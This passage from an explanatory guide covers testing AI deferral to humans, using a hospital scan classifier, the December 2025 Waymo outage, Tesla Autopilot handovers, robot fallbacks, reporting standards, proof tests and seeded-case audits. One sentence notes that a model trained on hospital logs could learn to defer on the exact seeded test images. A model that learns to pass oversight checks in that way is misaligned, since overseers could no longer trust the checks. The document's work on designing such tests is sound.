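A late reading can do as much harm as a wrong one. Suppose 10% of the readings arrive after a doctor has decided on treatment, and each does 10 units of harm, the same as an error. If 15% of the rest are wrong, the effective error rate is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 23.5%, and the value of deferral drops to 0.013 units per scan. It would drop to zero if about 18% of the readings came too late.

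A tester therefore needs four measurements from the recipient's side of the handover:

| What to measure | How to measure it | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the deferred cases | Compare the recipient's decisions with independent labels | A radiologist who is right on 95% of all scans but only 85% of deferred ones |
| Time to decision | Log when the system defers, when the case arrives and when the recipient decides | A short average wait that hides long waits at busy times |
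| Information passed on | Save exactly what the recipient saw | A referral that omits the patient's earlier scans |
| What the system does while waiting | Hold back the recipient's answer on purpose and watch | A car that stops in a traffic lane |

### The recipient's accuracy on deferred cases

The radiologist's overall record is a poor guide to the first measurement, because deferred scans are harder than average. A tester who used a 5% error rate from routine work would estimate the value at 0.05 units per scan instead of 0.03.

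The hospital group can get a better figure from scans it has already labelled. Its enriched sample includes 400 deferred scans with blind labels, and a radiologist read each of them during normal work. If 60 of those readings disagree with the labels, the error rate is 15%, give or take 3.5 points. If we take the classifier's 40% error rate as exact, the monthly saving is between 2,300 and 3,700 units. The radiologist under test can't also be a labeller, and where a biopsy result exists, it is a better reference than another opinion.

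Evaluations often assume the recipient's accuracy instead of measuring it. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* examines a system that rules out some mammograms without a human reading and sends the rest to radiologists. The system ruled out 223 cancers, of which radiologists had missed 82 in ordinary practice, so automation would add 141 missed cancers. But the system also sent radiologists 66 cancers that they had missed in ordinary practice. If they now detected 10% of those, the net increase would be 134 missed cancers, and if they detected 70%, it would be 95. Only a test with radiologists can show where in that range the true number lies.

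### How a deferral changes human judgement

Simulations of people working with AI usually reuse decisions that people made on their own, assuming they would decide the same way after the AI defers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes, each with its own treatment. They treated three patients without AI and then six with it.

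The AI made a separate prediction for each cause. One group of clinicians saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld all its wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. These are the results for the conditions on which the system withheld its prediction, or would have done:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
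|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown, most of them wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld, clinician told of the deferral | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or the remaining predictions on the screen may have drawn their attention to other causes.

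Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference. The study used an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so the size of the effect could differ on a ward. The result is still a good reason to measure false negatives separately and to include first-time users among the recipients.

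An earlier experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), used wildlife conservation data and found that people judged more accurately when they were told the system had deferred but were not shown its prediction. Jabbour and colleagues point out that these participants saw either all of the AI's output or none of it, whereas the clinicians saw part of it. The two results suggest that the tester should use the real referral screen, with the same message and remaining predictions.

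Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) ran three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3% of the training images. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class.

Pesenti and colleagues tested whether a lopsided mix affects people by asking 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Participants who saw equal numbers of each got 75% right, compared with 65% or 66% for those who saw a 90–10 split. The overall difference was not significant in the main analysis, but the pattern within each class was. Participants correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies in the even mix and 62% when nine in ten images were smooth.

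Research on airport screening and mammography would predict the opposite, that people miss more of whichever class is rare. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. Their evidence is exploratory, and trained radiologists may behave differently. Still, a tester who gives radiologists a balanced set of deferred scans could overstate their accuracy, so the test should keep the proportions in which scans arrive in practice.

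### The Waymo outage of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that is unsure may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The slow responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

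Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for remote help rose well above normal. The cars wait until a remote worker answers, so some stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

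Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had causes other than the backlog, such as ordinary congestion. But the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported after a city hearing that stopped Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

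Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages. Those outages showed that staff could answer a modest number of cars, but not whether they could handle a surge across a much larger fleet. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and argued that it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

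Waymo's own timeline fits the first part of that criticism. The second part is harder to judge. The cars had coped for about five hours before the surge, but once it began, Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend the service.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At the hearing, it described a new triage system but declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge the team could handle now. With fewer requests, cars cross more dark signals without confirmation, so a test of the change should count unsafe crossings as well as waiting times.

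The same event can increase requests for help and cut off the staff who answer them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith pointed out that cars with no wireless connection could not receive remote help. Smith also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking others. In that situation, staff may have to free particular cars first.

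### How fast a queue grows

Suppose a remote team can answer 600 requests an hour and usually receives 300. A power cut raises arrivals to 1,500 an hour. After one hour, the team has answered 600 and 900 are waiting. If staff answer them in order, the newest request will wait 900 ÷ 600 = 1.5 hours.

In general, if a requests arrive per hour and the team clears s of them, then after t hours

backlog = (a − s) × t, and wait for the newest request = (a − s) × t ÷ s.

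Here, every minute of the surge adds a minute and a half to the wait. After 80 seconds, 20 requests are in the queue and the wait passes two minutes. If a supervisor notices the problem after ten minutes, 150 cars are already waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes.

The backlog also lasts much longer than the surge. When requests return to 300 an hour, the team can reduce the queue by only 300 an hour, so it needs another three hours to clear the 900. Daily averages don't show the surge or the backlog, because one hour at 1,500 requests and 23 hours at 300 average 350 an hour, well within the team's capacity.

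Doubling the team to 1,200 an hour would cut the backlog after one hour to 300 and the longest wait to 15 minutes. That wait is still far too long for a car in the middle of an intersection, so the tester should find out what the system does when an answer takes 15 minutes, even if the operator plans to hire more staff. Smith similarly distinguishes between a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state while it waits for help and one that just pauses in a traffic lane.

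These figures assume a steady flow of requests that all take equally long. Real queues can be worse. Smith warns that sorting and assigning requests poorly can create delays beyond those caused by a shortage of staff. A first-come, first-served rule, for example, might leave a request about a car blocking an ambulance waiting behind 100 requests about safely parked cars.

### Handovers that come too late

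A recipient with no queue can still receive a case too late. One example comes from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation of Tesla Autopilot mentioned earlier. Fortune (2022) reported from the agency's documents that Autopilot gave up control, on average, less than a second before impact. A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres in a second, and a driver who wasn't already watching the road could do very little in that time.

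Drivers using Autopilot were supposed to be watching the road, and when NHTSA widened the investigation, it noted that Tesla describes the system as one that supports and assists the driver. NHTSA later estimated when an attentive driver could first have seen the hazard in 109 crashes with enough data. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, it was visible more than ten seconds before. Drivers often had time to react, but they needed to notice the danger before Autopilot handed back control.

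NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's design before a 2023 recall did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In its closing summary, the agency added that the controls and warnings were insufficient in certain circumstances for a system that needs constant supervision, and noted that Tesla had agreed in its defect report.

To catch handovers that come too late, the tester can compare how long the recipient has before the decision is due with how long the recipient needs to notice the case, understand it and act. If the recipient needs more time than is left, the handover fails, even if there was a good reason for it. Testers should measure the time needed with people who are busy with something else, since many real handovers will go to people who are busy.

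The amount of warning needed depends on the fallback. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, trained humanoid robots to perform flips and to switch to a backup controller when a fall seemed likely. In simulation, their system gave an average warning of 0.42 seconds. This is useful to another controller, which can take over within a single control step, but almost useless to a person. Handing over earlier would give any recipient more time but would also interrupt more flips that would have succeeded.

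### When the fallback is a rule or another controller

Some fallbacks involve no person at all. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, simulated cars that receive hazard warnings from other cars, some of which send false reports. A car with weak or conflicting evidence withholds its decision and waits for more. If it is still unsure when it reaches the supposed hazard, a fixed rule decides whether it changes its route. The study compared three such rules with two published systems, HTEMD and TCEMD, that never abstain:

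| What decides the unsure cases | Real hazards missed | Needless detours |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the route | 14.2% | 6.7% |
| Follow the best guess so far | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Always take the detour | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| TCEMD, never unsure | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| HTEMD, never unsure | 21.0% | 10.7% |

When unsure cars did nothing, they missed slightly more hazards than TCEMD did. Abstention led to fewer missed hazards than TCEMD only when a rule resolved the unsure cases. Doing nothing still missed fewer hazards than HTEMD and caused the fewest needless detours. Among cars that had received at least one report, the abstaining system made wrong firm decisions in 5.1% of encounters, compared with 10.6% for TCEMD and 16.2% for HTEMD. The 5.1% figure is the same under all three rules, so it doesn't show what happens to the driver of an unsure car.

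The choice between the last two rules depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a needless detour. Compared with the best guess, always taking the detour lowers the rate of missed hazards by 1.2 points and raises the rate of needless detours by 4.3 points. If real and false hazards were equally common, always taking the detour would be worthwhile when a missed hazard is more than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless detour.

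All three rules apply to the same unsure cases, so Abasıkeleş-Turgut could compare them on the same simulation runs. Other testers can also apply different fallback rules to a log of real deferrals. This method doesn't work for human recipients, whose decisions can change with the message they see. The simulation also assumed perfect radio reception. In some runs where attackers faked their positions, the best-guess rule missed more hazards than TCEMD.

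A second controller can fail in ways that a simple failure count hides. Ju and colleagues gave their robot two backups. One aborts the flip and tries to land on its feet. The other accepts the fall and protects the head and hands. They tested the options in simulation with random disturbances:

| Backup | Flips completed | Falls | Head contact | Average peak head force in a fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
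| None | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% | 955 newtons |
| Abort only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% | 1,076 newtons |
| Protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% | 22 newtons |
| Both, with a failing abort switched to a protective fall | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% | 29 newtons |

The abort-only design had by far the fewest falls, but when an abort failed, the robot hit the ground in whatever position it was in. These falls were the most damaging of the three designs with a backup. Abort-only was still much safer than having no backup, because the robot's head touched the ground in 5.0% of attempts instead of 27.7%. Adding the protective fall for cases where the abort failed cut this to 1.6%, although the robot fell more often. A tester who counted only falls would therefore choose abort-only, despite its higher rate of head contact.

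The abort also became less reliable as conditions worsened. When started from states in which a handover would occur, it left the robot standing in every trial at the mildest level of disturbance and in 62% of trials at the strongest. Testing only under mild conditions would have overstated how well the fallback works under strong disturbances, where it is most needed.

Ju and colleagues tested the backups on a physical robot by triggering the handovers manually instead of waiting for natural failures. The abort returned the robot to its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective fall protected the head and hands in 12 of 16. They also changed the alarm threshold so that the full system would hand over more often, and the system achieved its aim in 15 of 18 trials. The samples are small, but the trials tested the handover and the fallback together on real hardware.

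### An end-to-end drill

Separate measurements can miss problems that appear only in combination. A radiologist with 20 scans waiting may read each one faster and less accurately than usual. A drill tests the whole chain under load, from the trigger to the action someone takes on the answer. Smith calls for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman wants regulators to demand some sort of proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. The hospital group could run such a test as follows.

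The tester prepares 30 scans that should trigger a deferral, with known answers, using the methods described earlier for building cases. All 30 show the same detector fault, because a real surge would probably have a single cause. Someone outside the radiology team keeps the list of test scans, stops test results from entering patient records and ends the drill if a real patient's urgent scan is about to wait too long. The tester writes down the pass marks in advance. In this example, every scan must reach a radiologist, 95% must be read within 60 minutes, and the error rate must not exceed the 15% measured in normal work.

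Radiologists know that drills take place but not when, because with notice they might clear their queue or look out for test scans. The tester feeds in the 30 test scans over one hour on a busy Monday morning, when the team normally receives six deferred scans an hour and can read 12.

The tester can calculate the backlog before the drill. The team receives 36 scans in the hour and reads 12, which leaves 24 waiting, the last of them for two hours. Scans that arrive in the second half of the hour will miss the 60-minute limit, and the backlog will take another four hours to clear. The drill is still worth running because it shows how people respond, which the tester can't calculate. Someone may notice the common fault within minutes and call in a second radiologist, or everyone may assume that a colleague is dealing with it. The tester can also compare the error rate on scans read during the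 surge with the normal rate.

For each scan, the log should show when the classifier deferred, when the scan arrived, when the radiologist opened it and when the reading reached the treating doctor. The last step matters because an answer can arrive and have no effect. Smith speculates that Waymo's remote workers could reach the cars but could not recommend anything the cars would accept. The tester should also record how long real patients' scans waited during the drill, since a surge of deferrals can delay unrelated work.

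In a second drill, the tester disconnects the link to the radiologist on a copy of the system and sends the same scans. The classifier should hold them and raise an alarm. The software may instead drop the scans without an alert or release the withheld answers after a time limit, and both outcomes are easy to overlook. If it releases the answers, the hospital will be acting on answers that are wrong 40% of the time, with nobody available to check them.

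Even if all 30 scans arrive, they come from one surge on one morning. A hospital that relies on deferral at night, when a single radiologist is on duty, needs to run a drill at night.

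## Reporting the result and repeating the test after release

The hospital group tested its classifier twice, on 1,000 filtered scans before release and later on the weighted sample of 1,200. In both tests, the error rate was 1.9% on the scans the classifier answered. That figure alone doesn't show that the classifier deferred on no scans in the first test and on 400 in the second.

### A reporting table

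A table of counts solves this. The scoring sheet holds the estimates, while this table shows how much evidence there is for them (the dates are invented too):

| | Test before release | Test on real use |
|---|---|---|
| Date, model version, threshold | March 2026, version 1, 0.90 | June 2026, version 1, 0.90 |
| Source of the scans | Scans on which two experts agreed | Random draws from three score bands |
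| Excluded, and why | Number unknown (experts disagreed) | 0 |
| Tested | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Occasions (scans the classifier would get wrong) | 19 | 194 |
| Triggers | 0 | 400 |
| Forced answers scored on deferred scans | 0 of 0 | 400 of 400, with 160 wrong |
| Fallback decisions checked | 0 of 0 | 400 of 400, with 60 wrong |
| Errors on answered scans | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) | 34 of 800 (1.88% after weighting) |
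| Errors in the whole workflow | Unknown | 2.14% after weighting |
| Planned but not run | Nothing | Drill at night |

The 2.14% includes the radiologist's mistakes. In a month, the classifier makes 1,840 errors on the scans it answers, and a radiologist who misreads 15% of the 2,000 deferred scans adds 300.

The row on exclusions needs to list every filter in the order the tester applied them, with a count and a reason for each. Wu sets a good example by stating plainly that the filter removed every "not determinable" case. Wu also discloses that the precision figures in a second experiment, on forecasting how cases will end, leave out roughly 9,098 cases that had not ended by the close of the test period. Wu warns against quoting those figures as headline accuracy, because nobody knows at the time of scoring whether a case will end in time. The hospital's filter has the same problem, because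 nobody knows when a scan arrives whether two experts would agree on it.

The last row is less common. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) set out a four-level test plan for a robot controller and state which levels they ran in simulation and which they did not. They also insist on reporting the robot's collision rate together with how often it falls back on stopping or calling a person, because a robot that stops constantly is safe but not useful.

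For a chatbot, the first row should also give the interface, the search setting and the number of runs. In the ChatGPT audit by Encarnación and colleagues, the six refusals on BBQ came from four questions, all with web search off. Three of those questions drew a refusal in only one of three identical runs, and only one question drew refusals through both the website and the API. Reporting only "six triggers" would make the mechanism look much more consistent than it was. The date matters too, because the API model name used in the audit ends in "latest", and a developer can point such a name at a newer model without changing the name.

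### What medical guidance asks for

In *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers report how many subjects they planned to test, tested, analysed and left out, and that they give rates as fractions as well as percentages. It also recommends counting ambiguous results separately for people with and without the condition.

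The FDA advises against discarding ambiguous results. It suggests, as one option, calculating accuracy twice, counting them first as positive and then as negative. Suppose a test on 100 people with a disease gives 90 positive, 5 negative and 5 ambiguous results. Its sensitivity is 95% if the ambiguous results count as positive and 90% if they count as negative. Dropping them gives 90 ÷ 95 = 94.7%, which is close to the higher figure.

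Medical researchers have a similar standard called STARD. The EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* says researchers should report how often indeterminate results occurred, why they occurred, and how they were handled. It describes a worst case, in which every indeterminate result counts as an error, and a best case, in which every one counts as correct. For the hospital's month, the error rates are 3.84% in the worst case and 1.84% in the best, the same range as when a vendor keeps the withheld answers secret.

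*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the standard for AI. Its checklist covers exclusions in the order applied, the reasons for each cut-off and whether the researchers fixed it in advance, the handling of indeterminate results, and a diagram of how participants moved through the study. No item mentions abstention or requires researchers to report how well the fallback did on the cases it received. Researchers could therefore complete the checklist and leave out the row on fallback decisions.

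A completed form can also have gaps. Researchers filled in a copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for a preprint, but the entry on whether outputs are stored and auditable is blank. Evaluators can score a system's forced answers later only if its outputs were stored.

In a January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, FDA asks developers to explain how they set any thresholds, account for every enrolled subject in a table, and assess any differences between the tested and released versions. FDA also recognises that some devices need a test of the person and the model working together. All these FDA documents contain nonbinding recommendations. The draft is still labelled "Not for Implementation", and FDA has placed the final version on the B-list of its guidance topics.

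### Four levels of claim

A developer can have good evidence that a deferral mechanism exists and none that it helps anyone. Each row below pairs a claim that goes beyond its evidence with one that the evidence supports:

| What the evidence shows | Unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanism exists | "A radiologist checks every scan the classifier is unsure about." | "The software has a rule that sends scans scoring below 0.90 to a radiologist. No scan in the test scored that low." |
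| It acts on built cases | "The classifier catches 80% of faulty scans." | "The classifier deferred 240 of 300 scans with an artificial black strip, and 6 of the 300 originals." |
| It lowers error on weighted real cases | "Deferral stops 82% of the classifier's errors." | "Deferral withholds an estimated 30% of the classifier's errors in a normal month. Counting the radiologist's own mistakes, it lowers the error rate from 2.64% to 2.14%." |
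| The whole handover works under load | "Radiologists read uncertain scans promptly, even at busy times." | "In a Monday-morning drill with 30 extra deferrals in an hour, all 30 scans reached a radiologist, but only 15 met the one-hour limit." |

The 80% claim generalizes from a black strip to every fault, and the 82% claim uses the unweighted result from the enriched sample. The last supported claim is based on the assumption that the drill went as the queue calculation predicted. That result is a failure, so the group can't yet claim that the handover works under load, however good its other results are.

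Evidence about the same system can reach different levels for different inputs. The group has weighted evidence for ordinary low-scoring scans, but it has only constructed test cases for the detector fault that occurs once in 100,000 scans. A single sentence covering both would have to be limited to the weaker claim.

### How a reviewer uses the table

Suppose the developer writes, "The classifier's error rate is below 2% because uncertain scans go to a radiologist." A reviewer with only the first test's column can check the figure and the explanation separately. The row on answered scans supports the figure, at least for scans on which experts agree. The row on triggers shows zero, so the test doesn't support the claim that deferral kept the error rate low. The two "0 of 0" entries confirm that the test gave no information about what deferral prevented or what the radiologist decided. The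 reviewer should return the sentence for revision, or cut it to the error rate and the kind of scan it applies to.

A partly filled row can be just as informative. Suppose the second test had 400 triggers but scored only 250 forced answers, 100 of them wrong. The developer might report a 40% error rate among deferred scans. But the 150 missing answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the rate across all 400 could be anywhere from 25% to 62.5%. With a radiologist who misreads 15% of scans, deferral breaks even at 25%, so the reviewer needs to know why those answers are missing before accepting that deferral has a net benefit.

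The reviewer should also compare the threshold and version in the table with those in use today. Wu's forecasting system stores raw scores so that its operators can change thresholds without releasing new software. The system can therefore start abstaining on very different cases without any change in its release history.

### Why one test does not last

FDA's draft lists many reasons a device's performance may change after release, including new patient groups, shifts in the input data, corrupted records and changes in how people use the device. FDA adds that users may be less likely to notice such changes when the process is highly automated. Changes in a rarely used safeguard are even easier to miss, because a lack of deferrals may look like a sign that the system is working well.

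Confidence scores can go out of date while the software stays the same. Wu used older cases to correct the forecasting system's scores, then applied the correction to newer ones. It slightly worsened the ranking of cases, which Wu attributes to a change in how often each outcome occurred. The scores were also far off in absolute terms. In one group with a predicted chance of about 2%, the outcome occurred 9% of the time. A threshold set on scores like these wouldn't correspond to the probability its operators expect.

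Generative systems have more parts that can change. In August 2026, FDA asked for public comment on a discussion paper, which sets no policy, about medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the model, prompts, guardrails or user interface of such devices can change. The discussion paper also considers how to weigh too many escalations against too few in devices that sort patients by urgency. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. A hospital that buys a product built on another company's model may not hear about an update.

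Not every change calls for a complete new test:

| Change | What can go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Scores run higher, so hard cases clear the old threshold | The weighted sample, with new forced answers |
| New threshold | More missed errors or more work for the fallback | The calculation, from stored scores and labels, and the drill if deferrals rise |
| New scanner or clinic | Confident errors on unfamiliar images | A separate sample from that source |
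| New radiologists or referral screen | Worse or slower decisions | Accuracy on deferred scans, and the drill |
| Update to the surrounding software | The score no longer reaches the rejector | The connection check on a copy of the system |

### Proof tests

Some failures occur without any known change. Emergency valves and alarms, for example, may sit idle for years, and a valve that has rusted open looks normal until someone needs it to close. Industrial engineers therefore run a *proof test*, in which they operate the valve at fixed intervals to check that it still works.

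The interval determines how long a hidden failure can last. Let λ be the number of hidden failures a year and T the time between tests in years. A failure is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. If someone repairs it as soon as a test finds it, the share of time during which the safeguard is broken is

average unavailability ≈ λ × T ÷ 2.

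With one hidden failure in five years, λ is 0.2 per year. Yearly tests give 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 10%, and monthly tests give 0.2 × (1 ÷ 12) ÷ 2, or about 0.8%. The formula is an approximation that works when λ × T is small, and the exact figure for yearly testing is 9.4%.

The hospital can use this to decide how often to test. With a radiologist who misreads 15% of deferred scans, deferral saves 3,000 units a month while it works. The group loses an average of 300 units a month if the connection is broken 10% of the time, but only 25 if it is broken 0.8% of the time. Moving from yearly to monthly tests therefore saves about 3,300 units a year for 11 extra tests, so the extra tests are worthwhile if each costs less than 300 units.

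This reasoning suits the connection between the classifier and the radiologist, which either works or doesn't, much better than it suits the learned part. A valve that closes in a test will probably close in an emergency, but a classifier can defer on every black strip and still answer confidently on scans from a new machine. Suppose the monthly test reveals only 60% of the hidden failures. The other 40% occur at a rate of 0.08 a year, and if nobody looks for them in five years, they alone make the safeguard unavailable for about 0.08 × 5 ÷ 2 = 20% of the time. Adding new kinds of test case would help far more than testing weekly instead of monthly, which would barely help.

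The failure rate, λ, is also harder to estimate for a model. A manufacturer can estimate it from thousands of similar valves that wear out at a fairly steady pace. A model that the developer replaces every few months has no such history, and its failures are likely to cluster around updates and new kinds of input. Replacing a valve also restores the old protection, whereas retraining a model to fix one fault can change its behaviour on cases it used to handle well. The hospital should therefore test on a regular schedule and after every known change, and treat the 10% and 0.8% only as a guide to the relationship.

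### Random audits of answered cases

Only deferred scans routinely get a second look. To find scans the classifier should have deferred but answered instead, the group can use a random number generator to pick about 400 answered scans a month for a radiologist to read without seeing the classifier's answer.

At an error rate of 1.88%, the audit should find seven or eight errors. Fifteen or more would occur by chance in only about one month in a hundred, so 15 would be a reasonable threshold for investigating. But if the true error rate doubled, a single month's audit would reach that threshold only about half the time. The group can detect an increase more reliably by combining several months of results, or by drawing more scans from bands where it expects errors and weighting them as before.

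Re-reading only the scans that a doctor has questioned would take less work, but it can't give an error rate, because a doctor may accept a wrong answer without questioning it. The FDA makes the same point about studies that recheck only the cases on which two diagnostic tests disagree, since both tests may be wrong when they agree.

### Seeded cases

Airport security already tests a rarely needed response during normal work. Software inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags, and reveals that the threat was fictional after the screener responds. Supervisors get a record of detections without waiting for real weapons.

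The hospital can seed its workflow in the same way, with ten old scans a week under invented patient names. Each scan has a biopsy-confirmed answer and scored below 0.90 when the group last tested the current version, so the classifier should defer on all ten. If the connection is completely broken, the first seeded scan will reveal it. If one deferral in ten is lost, the chance of missing the fault falls to about 35% after a week and 1% after a month. A fault that affects one deferral in a hundred would probably go unnoticed for months, and the group would need about 30 weeks to collect the 299 failure-free triggers for a 99% reliability claim.

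Airport screening mainly tests the person, whereas the hospital's seeded scans test the classifier, the connection and the radiologist together. The group needs the same logging and protection of patient records as in the drill, and should exclude the seeded scans from the live trigger rate. It should also replace the scans regularly, because radiologists may recognise them and a developer who trains on hospital logs could teach the next version to defer on those exact images.

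### Alarms on the trigger rate

The classifier normally defers on about 67 scans a day, so the group doesn't have to wait for an audit to notice that deferrals have stopped. If the mechanism is working, the chance of 500 ordinary scans in a row without a deferral is about 1 in 24,000. An alarm set to go off after 500 such scans would detect a complete break within about four hours at the average pace of work, and would go off by chance only about once a year. Counting scans instead of hours avoids false alarms on quiet nights. The detector fault triggers the mechanism about once a month at most, so the group can't infer much from a lack of deferrals for that fault and has to rely on seeded cases.

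A surge in deferrals can fill the queue long before it shows up in a daily total, so a rising deferral rate needs a faster alarm. The radiologists can read 12 deferred scans an hour, so six waiting scans take half an hour to read. An alarm set at six would have gone off about 15 minutes into the Monday drill, early enough to call in help before anyone missed the one-hour limit.

Even a steady rate can mislead, as it did with Chandrasekaran's system. An average can also hide a failure at one site. Suppose a clinic that sends 5,000 scans a month loses its connection to the radiologist. The group's total would fall only from about 2,000 deferrals to 1,900, which probably wouldn't trigger the main alarm. A separate alarm for that clinic, also set at 500 scans without a deferral, would go off after about three days.
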